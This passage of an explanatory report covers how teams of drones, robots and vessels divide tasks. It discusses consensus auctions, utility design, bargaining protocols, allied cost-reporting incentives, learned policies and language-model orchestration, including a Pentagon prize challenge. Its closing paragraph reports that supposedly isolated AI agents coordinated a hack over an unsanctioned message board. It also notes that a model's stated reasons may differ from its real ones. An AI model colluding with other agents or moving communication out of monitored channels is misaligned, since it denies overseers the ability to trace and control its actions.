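A network partition is a break in communications that splits a team into groups that cannot exchange messages. Suppose the link between B and C fails before the three vehicles in the first example have exchanged any bids. A and B compare their bids and agree that A will go to the site. C receives no bids and keeps its own claim. A and C then both travel to the site, even though both groups followed the algorithm correctly.

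| | A's record | B's record | C's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link broken | A, 8 | A, 8 | C, 9 |
| One round after reconnection | A, 8 | C, 9 | C, 9 |
| Two rounds after reconnection | C, 9 | C, 9 | C, 9 |

When the link returns, A has to give up the task to C. A has wasted its journey and must also release every task it claimed after this one, so one duplicate can force the team to reassign much of the plan. The bids may also be out of date. A might be one minute from the site and C still far away, but C's bid of 9 beats A's 8 unless the vehicles recalculate. If A has already photographed the site, the lists of bids and winners do not show it, so the team needs a separate message for finished work to prevent C from photographing the site again.

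A partition can also leave a task undone. Suppose all three vehicles agree that C will take a task, the link breaks, and C then crashes. A and B still list C as the holder, so neither goes to the site. They could cancel C's claim after some silence, but C might be intact and out of contact, as could happen in the underwater mine hunt that Sariel and colleagues simulated. A shorter wait produces more duplicates, while a longer one delays abandoned tasks. Duplicates are more serious in an attack, where they could kill people, than in a survey, where they only waste fuel.

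### Aircraft that are usually out of range

Consensus can also be too slow when links keep forming and breaking, because there is then no limit on how many rounds it may take. Pujol-Gonzalez, Cerquides and colleagues (2018), in *Decentralized dynamic task allocation for UAVs with limited communication range*, note that the delay matters little in slow-moving work such as watching the edge of a forest fire, where aircraft can keep to their old sections until they agree on new ones. For faster work, the researchers propose a method that doesn't require the whole team to agree.

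In one example, park rangers ask aircraft to check locations in a large natural park. A ranger gives each request to one aircraft within radio range, which becomes its owner. Only the owner can pass the request on, so two separated groups can't both claim it. Aircraft that meet broadcast their positions and requests, work out a new allocation in a fixed number of rounds, and hand requests over. Each then flies to the nearest location on its list. An aircraft with no requests flies back towards the ranger to collect more, and may meet others on the way. Because aircraft carry requests and pass them on, the requests can reach places that no unbroken chain of radio links could.

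In the simplest version, the owner gives each request to the nearest aircraft in range. Pujol-Gonzalez and colleagues found that this leads to the same decisions as a parallel auction among neighbours. But if many requests come from one area, the aircraft closest to it get nearly all of them while others stay idle. A second version adds a workload penalty of *k* × *n*^α for each aircraft, where *n* is the number of requests it has. In their main test, *k* was 1,000 and α was 1.25, so the first request adds 1,000 to an aircraft's penalty, the second about 1,380 and the third about 1,570.

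A parallel auction can't simply include this penalty, because when two aircraft met, the one with fewer requests would win all the requests, and the other would win them all back in the next cycle. In the workload version, the aircraft therefore exchange several rounds of estimates about the whole set of requests before reassigning any of them.

They tested the method only in simulation, on 2,430 problems. Each covered a month in which 5 to 20 aircraft, with radio ranges of 1 to 3 km, served 43,200 requests in an area of 100 km². The workload version reduced the average time between a request and an aircraft's arrival by 6% to 16% (18 to 36 seconds) compared with the neighbour auction. It did worst with few aircraft, because they were farther apart and met less often.

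The test compared the workload version with a central planner that had instant communication, not with CBBA itself. The planner used a greedy rule whose results CBBA would match on an unchanging network. With a 3 km radio range, the workload version was less than 1% slower than the planner. It therefore probably compares well with CBBA under these conditions, but the test doesn't measure how much CBBA's performance drops when links keep breaking.

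Single ownership also means that requests can be lost. If an aircraft crashes, its requests disappear with it, and Pujol-Gonzalez and colleagues leave the extra messages needed to prevent this to future work. If the old owner deletes a request during a handover and the new one never receives it, nobody will check that location. The method avoids the duplicates CBBA produces when the network is partitioned, but losing an aircraft or a handover message is more likely to leave a task undone.

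A team can also reduce the number of decisions it must agree on. Leong, Cao and Teo (2024), in *Dynamic Decentralized 3D Urban Coverage and Patrol with UAVs*, simulated 100 drones that watched seven buildings from 401 camera positions. The drones used CBBA, extended to let several vehicles share a task, only to decide which drones went to which building. At each building they flew round a closed loop and reversed direction when two of them met. If one drone is lost, its neighbours fly on until they meet another, which covers the gap without a new allocation. In ten half-hour runs the drones covered every position, although the reported results do not include a test with losses. However, nobody can predict exactly when a drone will return to a given position.

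### Fewer messages and shorter routes

In ordinary CBBA, every vehicle broadcasts its lists in every round, even if nothing in them has changed. This uses energy and crowds the radio channel, so messages can collide and get lost. In the event-driven version that Sao and colleagues published in September 2025, a vehicle broadcasts only after its list of bids or winners has changed. In the example with three vehicles and one site, all three would broadcast in round one but only B in round two, so they would agree after four messages instead of six.

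In simulations with 5 to 50 vehicles and 100 runs of each configuration, the event-driven version used up to 52% fewer messages than the other version when each vehicle could hold one task. The maximum reduction fell to 48% with two tasks per vehicle, 45% with three and about 40% with four to eight. The vehicles travelled the same average distance under both versions, as the theory predicts, because the change affects only when they send their records.

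The simulated network stayed connected and lost no messages, which probably favours the new version. If a message goes missing in ordinary CBBA, the sender repeats the information in the next round, but in the event-driven version the neighbour's record may stay out of date until the sender's lists change again. Sao and colleagues plan to study message loss, and they have not yet tried the algorithm on the small computers that drones carry. On a powerful desktop machine, the calculation took less than a second for small bundles but almost 99 seconds for 50 vehicles with the longest bundles. They consider this feasible for real-time use, but a drone at 50 km/h flies nearly 1.4 km in 99 seconds.

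CBBA gives each task to one vehicle, which is a limitation when a task may need several attempts. *Greedy Decentralized Auction-based Task Allocation for Multi-Agent Systems* (Braquet and Bakolas, 2021) lets several vehicles join the same task, each bidding what it would add to the team's result. If every vehicle has a 60% chance of completing a task, the first adds 60 percentage points to the chance of success, the second adds 24 and the third fewer than 10, so eventually a vehicle would add more by joining another task. The vehicles reach agreement in no more rounds than there are vehicles. But each vehicle holds only one task at a time, so it can't plan a route. This method has also been tested only in numerical simulations.

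*Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (Rodriguez, Koenig and colleagues, August 2026) focuses mainly on routes. The algorithm, GACA, keeps CBBA's two phases, but the robots bid on groups of nearby tasks. Before bidding, each robot links every task to its nearest neighbour and removes links until only separate chains remain. All the robots have the same map, so they get the same chains without exchanging messages.

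A robot can then claim a free chain by bidding the distance from the end of its current route to the nearer end of the chain. It can also claim part of a chain, or try to take all or part of one from another robot. When proposals conflict, the robots adopt the one whose complete set of routes has the shortest total length. In the two-site example that sent CBBA into a loop, the sites would form one chain. One robot could visit both in 11 km, whereas two robots visiting one site each would travel 20 km in total.

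Rodriguez and colleagues compared GACA with CBBA on 4,000 simulated maps, 1,000 for each of four team sizes from 5 to 20 robots. They scored each plan by dividing the shortest possible total distance by the distance the robots travelled, so the best possible plan scores 100%. The median score was about 97% for GACA and 81% to 84% for CBBA. GACA also tended to settle on a plan about one round sooner. In a further 3,280 problems with 10 to 50 tasks, GACA's average score stayed above roughly 90% and was lowest when there were many tasks for each robot.

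The gain is large, but the test favoured GACA. It measured total distance, which GACA is designed to minimise, while CBBA's guarantee applies to the total score. The robots were identical, had no limit on how many tasks they could take, and had the full task list from the start. They could also all hear each other, so the results do not show whether GACA keeps its advantage under the poor communication for which Choi and colleagues designed CBBA.

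## When do the vehicles really bargain?

Vehicles that share one goal have no reason to misstate their bids. When vehicles have private goals that conflict, whether they really bargain depends on who set those goals.

A designer may give vehicles separate interests as a method of computation, as in TraderBots, and can rewrite those interests if they lead to a bad plan. When the vehicles have different owners, no single designer can rewrite them all. If two allied countries each lend aircraft to a survey, neither can reprogram the other's aircraft.

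Marden and Roughgarden, in *Generalized Efficiency Bounds In Distributed Resource Allocation*, explain why goals set by a designer need different mathematics from goals held by separate owners. Economists who design auctions have to find out what the bidders privately want. Engineers set their vehicles' goals themselves, so they can skip that step. But they usually have no central authority to assign the tasks or to pick the best of several outcomes the vehicles might settle on.

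### Private goals that serve the team

Badly chosen private goals can make every vehicle worse off. *Learning in Large-Scale Games and Cooperative Control* (Marden, 2007) simulates 1,000 vehicles crossing a road network, each trying to keep its own journey short. There are two routes. Each has one stretch that always takes 1 unit of time and one that takes *k*/1000 units when *k* vehicles use it. A link that takes no time joins the two stretches that slow with traffic. Every vehicle ends up driving through both, and each journey takes 2 units. If half the vehicles took each route and none used the link, each journey would take 1.5 units.

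Marden's remedy adds a toll to each vehicle's calculation. On a congestible stretch with *k* vehicles, the toll is (*k* − 1)/1000, which is the total delay one vehicle causes the others. With the tolls, the total time falls from 2,000 units to about 1,500. As with the prices in Bertsekas's auction, nobody pays the toll.

In 2007 Gürdal Arslan, Jason Marden and Jeff Shamma turned the assignment of vehicles to targets into a game of this kind. A target can be anything that a vehicle might visit. Suppose that aircraft A and B can each photograph one of two sites. A clear picture of the northern site is worth 100 points to the team and one of the southern site 60. A gets a clear picture 90% of the time and B 50% of the time. The team's utility is the value of each site multiplied by the chance that at least one aircraft gets a clear picture of it, added up over the sites:

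*W* = Σ (value of site) × (1 − chance that every aircraft sent there fails)

If both aircraft go north, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the utility is 95.

It is better to reward each aircraft for its marginal contribution (the team's utility with the aircraft minus the utility without it) than for what it would score alone. If the rewards were solo scores, A would get 90 points in the north and 54 in the south, B would get 50 and 30, and both would fly north. If the rewards are marginal contributions and A is already in the north, B would get only 5 points there, because it raises the utility from 90 to 95, but 30 in the south.

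| | B goes north | B goes south |
|---|---|---|
| A goes north | Team 95 (A 45, B 5) | Team 120 (A 90, B 30) |
| A goes south | Team 104 (A 54, B 50) | Team 57 (A 27, B 3) |

Marden and Roughgarden point out that the designer could give every vehicle the whole team's utility as its reward, but then each vehicle would have to know where all the others were going. A vehicle can calculate its marginal contribution by knowing only about the vehicles at the sites it is considering.

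An allocation is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no vehicle can raise its own reward by changing its choice while the others keep theirs. When each vehicle's reward is its marginal contribution, at least one stable allocation always exists. The utility the team would have without A does not depend on what A does, so when A switches sites, its reward changes by exactly as much as the team's utility. For example, when A moves from south to north while B is in the north, A's reward and the team's utility both fall by 9. If vehicles switch one at a time, and only when they gain, the team's utility rises with every switch. Because the number of allocations is finite, the switching must eventually stop, and it can stop only at a stable allocation.

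The table has two stable allocations, worth 120 and 104 points to the team. The team has 104 points when A is in the south and B is in the north. A would lose 9 points by moving alone and B would lose 47, so neither moves, although the team can gain only if both do. The outcome can depend on which vehicle reconsiders first. If both start in the north and B reconsiders first, it goes south and the team gets 120. If A reconsiders first, the team gets stuck at 104. If both reconsider at the same moment, both fly south, then both return north because it is now more attractive, and the cycle repeats without end.

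### How bad can a stable allocation be?

Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, report that with marginal contributions every stable allocation in this type of problem is worth at least half as much as the best one. CBBA guarantees the same fraction, by a similar argument. If a copy of each aircraft in a stable allocation were sent to the original's place in the best allocation, the team's utility would be at least as high as in the best allocation. No copy would add more than its original would earn by moving there, and the original already earns at least that much, or it would have moved. The originals' rewards together cannot exceed the team's utility before the copies are added, because a second aircraft at a site always adds less than the first, so the copies at most double that utility.

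Rewards other than marginal contributions can do better in the worst case. Marden and Roughgarden give an example with two vehicles and three sites, where two vehicles at the same site produce √2 (about 1.41) times the value of one. Sites 1 and 2 are worth 1 each, and site 3 is worth 0.41. The first vehicle can reach sites 1 and 2, and the second can reach sites 2 and 3. The best plan sends the first to site 1 and the second to site 2, for a total of 2. But suppose the first vehicle has chosen site 2 and the second site 3, for a total of 1.41. Under marginal contributions, the first vehicle would earn 1 at either site it can reach, and the second would earn 0.41 at either of its sites, so neither has a reason to move.

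If vehicles at the same site instead share its value equally, the second vehicle would get 0.71 by joining the first at site 2, so it moves. The first vehicle's reward then drops from 1 to 0.71, so it leaves for site 1, and the team reaches the best plan. A stable allocation still always exists under equal sharing, but the best allocation may not be stable, whereas with marginal contributions it always is.

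Paccagnan and colleagues use a linear program (a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly) to compute the reward rule with the best worst-case guarantee. They find that rewards which do not reproduce the team's objective can guarantee significantly more than 50%. The designer does not need to know in advance how many sites there will be or which vehicle can reach which site. However, the guarantees apply only to stable allocations, and some versions of the problem have no known method that always finds one quickly.

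### A rule that can leave a bad plan

A vehicle that accepts only improvements can never leave the 104-point allocation. Shamma (2009) describes a learning rule called spatial adaptive play, which sometimes lets a vehicle choose a worse site. At each step, the rule picks one vehicle at random. That vehicle calculates its reward at every site, given the others' current choices, and then chooses a site with probability proportional to *e*^(reward/*T*), where *T* sets how random the choice is. These moves are steps in a calculation that the vehicles can run before takeoff.

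Suppose *T* is 10, A is in the south and B is in the north. On its turn, A compares 54 points for staying with 45 for going north, and goes north with a probability of 29%. If B has the next turn, it compares 5 points for staying with 30 for going south, and goes south with a probability of 92%, which puts the team in the best allocation. In the long run, the team's chance of being in a given allocation is proportional to *e*^(*W*/*T*), so the team spends about 78% of the steps in the best allocation and 16% in the other stable one. With *T* at 5, the best allocation's share rises to 95%.

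Lowering *T* makes the vehicles slower to leave a bad allocation. A's chance of leaving it at its turn is 14% with *T* at 5 and about one in 8,000 with *T* at 1. Marden and Roughgarden note that for rules of this kind, the time to reach the best outcome is either unknown or grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Shamma also describes a version, which he credits to the 2007 work with Arslan and Marden, in which the vehicle compares its current site with one randomly chosen alternative. This version needs less computing per step and has the same long-run probabilities.

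This is a game only in the mathematical sense, because a vehicle would gain nothing by reporting a false choice and would corrupt the calculation it was built to perform.

### Offers and counteroffers

Some designs come closer to human negotiation. P. B. Sujit, A. Sinha and D. Ghose proposed one for uncrewed aircraft in 2006. Each aircraft proposes a task for itself to its neighbours, which accept or refuse. If aircraft A proposes the northern site but aircraft B is better placed, B refuses and A has to propose another task.

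In *Simultaneous Task Subdivision and Assignment in the FRACTAL Multi-robot System*, Rossi, Aldama and Barrientos let robots divide a mission into tasks and assign them in one negotiation. They adapt Ariel Rubinstein's alternating-offers model, a well-known economic model of bargaining. In an ordinary auction, someone must divide the mission before the bidding starts, without knowing which tasks would suit which robot.

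In Rubinstein's model, two parties divide something of size 1. One proposes a split, and the other accepts it or makes a counteroffer. Every round of delay multiplies the value of any share by a party's discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses its patience. Suppose robot A has a factor of 0.9, robot B has 0.8, and A proposes first. A should offer B just as much as B could get by refusing. If B refused and made the next offer, it could secure 0.357, which after the delay is worth 0.8 × 0.357 = 0.286. So A offers 0.286 and keeps 0.714. The general formula for the first proposer's share is

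(1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_A δ_B)

where δ_A and δ_B are the two discount factors. The robot that loses less by waiting gets more of the work. (In this design work is a reward, so each robot tries to get as much of it as its battery and sensors allow.)

If both robots knew both factors, they could calculate the split without negotiating. In the FRACTAL system, each robot knows only its own factor and estimates the other's from the offers it receives. A survey area is also harder to divide than a number, because a robot can claim half of it in countless ways. Each robot therefore starts by claiming as much as it can, then keeps searching for smaller areas that overlap less with the other's claim until the two claims are compatible.

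In simulation, two robots agreed on how to divide an area after an average of 53 steps and 2.7 seconds, and three robots after 82 steps and 3.5 seconds. In another test, an aircraft that could not enter a no-fly zone rejected every proposal that would have given it part of the zone. Three aircraft also negotiated their positions as radio relays between two ground robots, with a power tower in the way, in under half a second. Rubinstein's formula covers only two parties. With three or more, a robot adds up its estimates for each opponent and divides by the number of robots, including itself. Rossi and colleagues took this rule of thumb from early tests. If each robot averaged over its opponents alone, the robots' expected shares might not add up to the whole.

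In *Negotiation of Target Points for Teams of Heterogeneous Robots*, Rossi, Aldama and colleagues later tested a version of the protocol on real robots. An operator marks points for the team to visit, as in a search for disaster victims, and the robots divide the points among themselves. The researchers first compared the negotiated plans with the shortest possible total distance in simulations with two to six robots and two to six points. The negotiated total distances were 15% to 65% longer, but the longest path of any single robot, which determines when the mission ends, was only 5% to 14% longer. The protocol tends to give every robot something to do, while the plan with the shortest total distance often leaves some robots idle.

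The physical test used three wheeled robots and five points in an area of 15 by 15 metres. The shortest possible total was 15.58 metres, and the robots agreed on plans of 17.87 and 18.01 metres under two settings of their discount factors, about 15% more. But the mission took 26.81 seconds, compared with 28.16 seconds for the plan with the shortest total, because no robot had to travel as far. (The paper describes the negotiated mission as about 4% slower, but by its own figures it was faster.)

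The robots' positions, batteries and sensors were the same in both settings. The only difference was that two robots swapped discount factors, which represent their patience. This changed which of them visited a point that both had claimed, because the less patient robot gave it up. In a human negotiation, patience reflects a real interest, such as a seller's need for cash. The designer chooses how patient each robot is, and a careless choice will make the plan worse for no reason connected with the mission.

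A test on one small layout shows little more than that the protocol runs on real machines. The number of messages it needs is a bigger obstacle to military use. Rossi and colleagues recommend a contract net where communication can't be guaranteed and a team leader can run the auction. They consider their own method suitable where no central computer is available or advisable and the radio works throughout the negotiation, but a team under jamming can't count on its radio.

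### When one vehicle is not enough

Vehicles may also have to negotiate about who works together. ASyMTRe-D, which Fang Tang and Lynne Parker presented in 2005, forms coalitions based on the information a task requires. For example, an aircraft whose satellite navigation has failed may still be able to do its part of a survey if a teammate sends it its position. A robot that lacks information requests it from the others, they reply with what they could supply and what resources that would take, and it chooses among the replies. The team therefore does not depend on one machine to search through all possible groups, though it may settle on a workable group that is not the best one.

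Around 2000, DARPA devoted a programme, Autonomous Negotiating Teams (ANTs), to this kind of negotiation. It aimed to have software agents allocate military resources among themselves fast enough to keep up with events. Several research groups worked on a shared test problem in which small fixed radars had to track moving objects. Each radar had three heads facing different directions but could use only one at a time, and the network needed measurements from about three radars at nearly the same moment to locate an object. When two objects came into view, the agents had to use a slow radio channel to agree on where each radar would look.

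A perfect allocation was useless if the tracked object had moved on before the agents agreed on it. Groups in the programme therefore developed methods that found a workable allocation quickly and improved it if there was time. The agents negotiated over scarce radar heads and radio time, but they had no real conflict of interest because every radar served the same tracking mission.

### Allies with a reason to mislead

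That changes when the vehicles have different owners. Suppose that three allied countries each contribute one aircraft to a mission that needs a radio relay and a survey. Each aircraft can do one task, and each country knows only its own costs:

| Country | Relay | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 |
| B | 14 | 13 |
| C | 18 | 20 |

The lowest-cost plan has A provide the relay and B the survey, for a total of 23. If the coalition assigns the work to whoever announces the lowest costs, A can avoid both tasks by announcing 30 for each, which raises the mission's cost to 31. Paying each country its announced cost does not help, because A would then announce a little more than 10 and keep the difference. A more capable negotiator, whether it runs on a formula or a language model, would not help either, because the better it served A's interests, the more effectively it would exaggerate A's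 costs.

Economists' solution is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. Each country announces its costs, and the coalition picks the plan with the lowest announced total. It then pays each country the cost of the best plan without that country, minus what the other countries' tasks cost in the chosen plan. Without A, the best plan would have B do the survey and C the relay, for 31. In the chosen plan, B's task costs 13, so A receives 31 − 13 = 18 and makes a profit of 8. By the same calculation, B receives 20 and makes a profit of 7, and C receives nothing.

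A cannot increase its profit by lying. Its profit is its payment minus its true cost, which comes to 31 − (13 + 10) = 8, where 13 + 10 is the true total cost of the chosen plan if the others are truthful. The 31 depends only on the other countries' announcements, so A can influence only which plan the coalition chooses. A gains most when that plan is the cheapest one, which an honest announcement brings about. If A announced 30, it would stay at home and lose the profit of 8. This profit equals A's marginal contribution, the amount by which its presence lowers the coalition's costs. A coalition of independent states has to pay this reward, whereas an engineer can write it into a vehicle's software.

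The payments make this mechanism a poor fit for a military coalition. It pays out 38 for work that costs 23, and some treasury has to cover the difference. Countries can also cheat together. If C announced 28 and 30 instead of 18 and 20, the plan would stay the same and C would still do nothing, but A and B would each receive 10 more. Allies who operate together for months have many chances to return such favours.

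Money is also a poor measure of what the countries are trying to protect. A government may refuse a task at any price because it could lose its only aircraft of that type, or because its parliament has forbidden flights over a certain area. Honest bids would also reveal how much fuel each aircraft has left and how good its sensors are, which armed forces often keep secret even from allies. Finally, the argument for honesty depends on the coalition finding the cheapest plan. With many vehicles and tasks, it may have to settle for an approximation, and then a country can again gain by bidding falsely.

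The closest civilian parallel is probably a commercial vehicle fleet that drivers can join and leave as they like. Lujak (2020), in a review of task allocation for such fleets, describes drivers who look after their own interests while sharing goals with the fleet, and who need an allocation method that is both fair and efficient. But these drivers can compare what jobs pay and decline those that pay too little.

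No armed force is publicly known to have fielded vehicles that bargain with each other on behalf of different owners. Allies can avoid the need for such bargaining if their officers divide the work before launch and assign each country's vehicles a fixed share. Each vehicle then negotiates only with others from its own country, so there is no reason to program it to mislead them.

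## What do machine learning and language models change?

In the methods described so far, engineers write the formula that scores a task and the rules that decide which vehicle gets it. Machine learning can replace some of this with a neural network, a formula whose settings come from practice on many example missions. Language models, which are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text, can turn the commander's order into a list of tasks, a step that must happen before allocation starts. Some researchers also let them allocate the tasks.

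### From learned bids to learned decisions

A neural network can adjust the bids in an auction without replacing the auction itself. *Edge-AI-Driven Learning-to-Rank for Decentralized Task Allocation in Circular Smart Manufacturing* (2026) describes a system that does this for factory machines. When a job arrives, each suitable machine calculates an ordinary bid by formula, and a small network on the machine calculates a correction from the machine's own state and the demand for shared resources. The software agent that offered the job combines the two numbers and picks the lowest corrected bid, so only one machine gets the job even if the corrections are poor.

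*SADCHER* (2025) reviews other systems in which a network scores each pairing of a robot with a task, and a matching algorithm uses the scores to choose the allocation. In the four-aircraft survey, the network would fill in the table of sixteen scores, and the Hungarian method would find the best allocation for those scores.

A trained policy goes further and picks a vehicle's next task directly. Engineers can train it to imitate an exact solver's answers to thousands of example problems, or they can use reinforcement learning, in which the network tries choices and receives a reward for good results. Reinforcement learning needs no solved examples, but *SADCHER* warns that it may spend a lot of time on plans that could never work.

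Both kinds of training usually take place on a central computer, while the trained network runs separately on each vehicle, an arrangement called centralised training with decentralised execution. For the survey, the training computer would simulate thousands of missions with access to all the information in them, including facts that no aircraft could know in flight. If aircraft D left the relay to photograph a site, the other aircraft's pictures would not arrive and the mission would score badly, so the computer would adjust the network to make that choice less likely. Engineers would then load a copy of the finished network onto each aircraft, which would choose its tasks in flight using only its own sensor readings and the messages it received.

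*Reinforcement Learning Based Heterogeneous Task Allocation Under Spatio-Temporal Environmental Uncertainty* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy for uncrewed surface vessels trained in this way. The reward comes only at the end of a mission and depends largely on how long the whole team takes, so a vessel gains nothing from a quick task that delays the others. The training computer runs each mission several times and reinforces the choices made in runs that beat the average.

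### Learning what to signal

In an auction, engineers decide what a message contains, such as "north, 9". Vehicles can instead learn during training what to send each other. A message is then a list of numbers with no assigned meaning. A computer can calculate how each number affected the receivers' choices and adjust the senders' and receivers' neural networks together until the messages improve the team's result.

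*Learning Altruistic Collaboration in Heterogeneous Multi-Team Systems* (Karam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this to teams that fight fires in separate regions and can lend each other robots. Some robots carry sensors and others carry water, and a region needs both. The network describes each team with 128 numbers. Before each decision, a team exchanges learned information with its direct neighbours, and the network then proposes which robots should move.

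A network can also learn how much weight to give each neighbour's information. *Graph Neural Planning and Predictive Control for Multi-Robot Communication-Constrained Unlabeled Motion Planning* (2026) uses this for robots that must reach a set of goals, any of which can be taken by any robot. Each copy of the network deals only with nearby robots, so the same network can run in teams of different sizes. The researchers tested it with 10 to 50 robots.

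Learned signals could save radio time if training keeps only what the receivers need. But the vehicles then need compatible networks. If one ally retrained the network in its aircraft, the other allies' aircraft might no longer be able to use its signals.

### How learned policies compare

Lin and colleagues tested their policy in simulated seas with moving storms, which slowed the vessels and blocked messages. Some tasks needed one vessel and others several, and new tasks appeared during the mission. The opponents included the consensus auction CBBA, the Hungarian method and a central planner that used a greedy rule. The table gives average mission times, in simulation steps, for one mix of tasks:

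| Vessels | Tasks | Learned policy | CBBA | Central greedy planner | Hungarian method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50 | 75.9 | 90.5 | 101.8 | 109.0 |
| 32 | 200 | 109.5 | 139.7 | 129.2 | 153.8 |
| 100 | 400 | 87.3 | 105.3 | 91.4 | 99.5 |

The policy had trained with only 12 to 30 vessels and 75 to 150 tasks, so its results with 100 vessels are encouraging. It finished 14% to 24% sooner than CBBA across all 18 combinations of team size and task mix. But its lead over the central greedy planner shrank from 25% with 12 vessels to 5% with 100, and mission times varied so much from run to run that a 5% difference could be chance.

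The storms also put the other methods at a disadvantage. Their cost formulas assumed calm water, while the learned policy was trained in storms of the same kind. Under central planning, a vessel could act only if its report reached the planner and the planner's command reached the vessel, and CBBA needed several rounds of messages. A fairer test would give the auction a cost formula that allowed for typical storm delays. Lin and colleagues also don't report computing times or how far the policy was from the best possible plan.

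Karam and colleagues trained a network on an exact solver's answers for 3 to 7 teams and tested it on 1,800 further problems of the same sizes. On average, it fell short of the solver's score by 6.85% of what the teams would have scored if no robot had moved. For example, if staying put scored −100 and the best reassignment scored −60, the network would score about −67. When the network did not account for where other robots were likely to go, the average shortfall was 9.64%.

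These problems were probably easier than average, because the researchers left out any that the solver could not finish within an hour. The network matched the solver's decision for 90% of the robots, but a rule that never moved any robot would have matched 82%. When the solver moved a robot, the network chose the right destination only 67% of the time.

The network was much faster than the exact solver on large problems. These are single runs of the full sequence of decisions:

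| Teams | Robots | Exact solver | Learned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0.78 s | 0.10 s |
| 6 | 18 | 35.4 s | 0.23 s |
| 7 | 21 | over 60 min | 0.29 s |
| 50 | 150 | over 60 min | 66 s |

With 50 teams, far more than in training, one decision took about 3 seconds and improved the score by 16% over leaving every robot in place. The score under the best possible reassignment is unknown.

The exact solver here searches through the possible allocations one by one, which makes it a weak baseline. *Stratified Topological Autonomy for Long-Range Coordination (STALC)* (2025) reports the opposite result for a different problem, in which robots plan routes and can keep watch over each other as they move. A well-formulated exact method found the best plan in under 5 seconds for teams of up to 200 robots, while a learned policy's plans got worse as teams grew. Engineers should therefore check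 whether a better exact method exists before they replace an exact solver with a learned network.

Karam and colleagues also ran ten trials with 15 physical robots and a simulated fire. Teams that used the network put out the fire in all five of their trials, and teams with fixed membership did so in two of five. In the other three, one region started with no water-carrying robots, so a fixed team could not succeed. In the two trials that both methods completed, the network's teams took slightly longer because robots spent time travelling. The experiment shows that reallocating robots helps, but a simple auction might have sent water-carrying robots to the region that lacked them just as well.

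### Orders in plain language

Language models can turn an order into tasks, propose an allocation, or work one out by exchanging messages with other robots' models. Two systems from 2023, SMART-LLM and RoCo, became common starting points. SMART-LLM breaks a household instruction into smaller tasks, identifies which robots have the necessary skills, and writes a program that assigns the work. Different robots can do separate steps of "Cook the potato and put it in the Fridge", while toasting a slice of bread may need several robots to work together. RoCo gives each robot arm its own language model. The models exchange messages to form a plan and revise it if a check finds a problem, such as a collision between the arms.

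*Phase-Adaptive LLM Framework with Multi-Stage Validation for Construction Robot Task Allocation* (2025) reports a replication of SMART-LLM. A run counts as a success only if the robots complete the whole task and the plan makes the best possible use of them. Some runs failed because the robots could not execute the model's code. A retry then started over from the original instruction, with another costly call to a very large model. The replication found that checking the output in stages made the system more reliable. The paper's own system gives the model a finished list of tasks and asks it only to assign them, which is the same job an auction does.

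*UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) applies language models to drone reconnaissance. An operator describes the mission in one sentence. A model at the ground station uses an aerial map to find the places to inspect, then writes and runs code that divides those places among the drones so that the routes are similar in length. Each drone carries a smaller model that checks whether the drone has found the incident. In simulation, the drones located the incident in 244 of 255 missions (95.7%), although there were also false alarms.

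Adding drones had a limited effect on the flight time, which was about 332 + 174/*N* seconds with *N* drones. One drone took 506 seconds, two took 419 and five took 367, and no number of drones could bring the time below 332.

Discussion between models takes more computation. In *DynaHMRC* (2026), robots of different types use language models to divide the work without a central planner. Teams with two types of robot used an average of about 117,000 to 153,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per task, and teams with three types used 185,000 to 241,000. These averages were 21% to 90% higher than those for COHERENT, an earlier system with a central task assigner, in the same tests. *DynaHMRC* covers teams with two to four types of robot and warns that much larger teams may face longer delays.

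### The Pentagon's prize for spoken orders

In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the US Navy launched a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". DIU (2026) describes it as software that turns a commander's intent, expressed by voice, text or touch, into action by vehicles of any make. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the warfare group, wanted commanders to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language instead of clicking through menus. Companies compete in increasingly difficult rounds and drop out if they fail one.

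At least two of the accepted entries include OpenAI's models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026). Unnamed people told the newspaper that the technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the drones or have authority over targets. In one entry, Noda AI's software controls the drones, but a diagram in the entry places OpenAI's software between the operator and the machines, under the heading "Orchestrator".

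Translating an operator's order into tasks can matter as much as controlling the vehicles. Suppose an operator says, "Photograph the three sites, northern one first, and keep the link up." If the language model schedules the communications relay only until the northern pictures arrive, the aircraft may divide the listed tasks perfectly and still lose the pictures of the other two sites.

The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes a six-month competition in five phases, from software development to real-world testing. The Pentagon had published no results ten months after the launch. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced on 19 November 2026 that it would publish them when the challenge ended. Evaluators have tested entries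 live and considered whether they reduce the operator's workload and work with a range of vehicles, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. There are no public figures for how often the entries misunderstand an order.

### Guarantees and audits

None of the learned policies above comes with guarantees like CBBA's. But those guarantees may not hold in a storm or under jamming, where a policy trained in similar conditions may be the better choice, though it is hard to know whether real conditions will resemble those in training.

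Hand-written checks can restore part of what is lost. In the firefighting system, one fixed rule blocks any transfer that would leave a team without a sensing robot. Another allows a robot to move only if its new team would gain more than its old team would lose. But the second rule considers each robot separately, so two robots from different teams could both move to fill the same gap.

Finding out why a vehicle took a task is also harder. In an auction, investigators can compare the bids and trace a bad one to its cause, such as a score that left out the fuel for the flight home. The firefighting network has 279,090 adjustable numbers, and no single number explains a decision. Language models leave messages that people can read, but a model's stated reason may not be the real one, and the record is complete only if the models use the channels that engineers monitor. METR's *Brief independent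 investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI software agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack.

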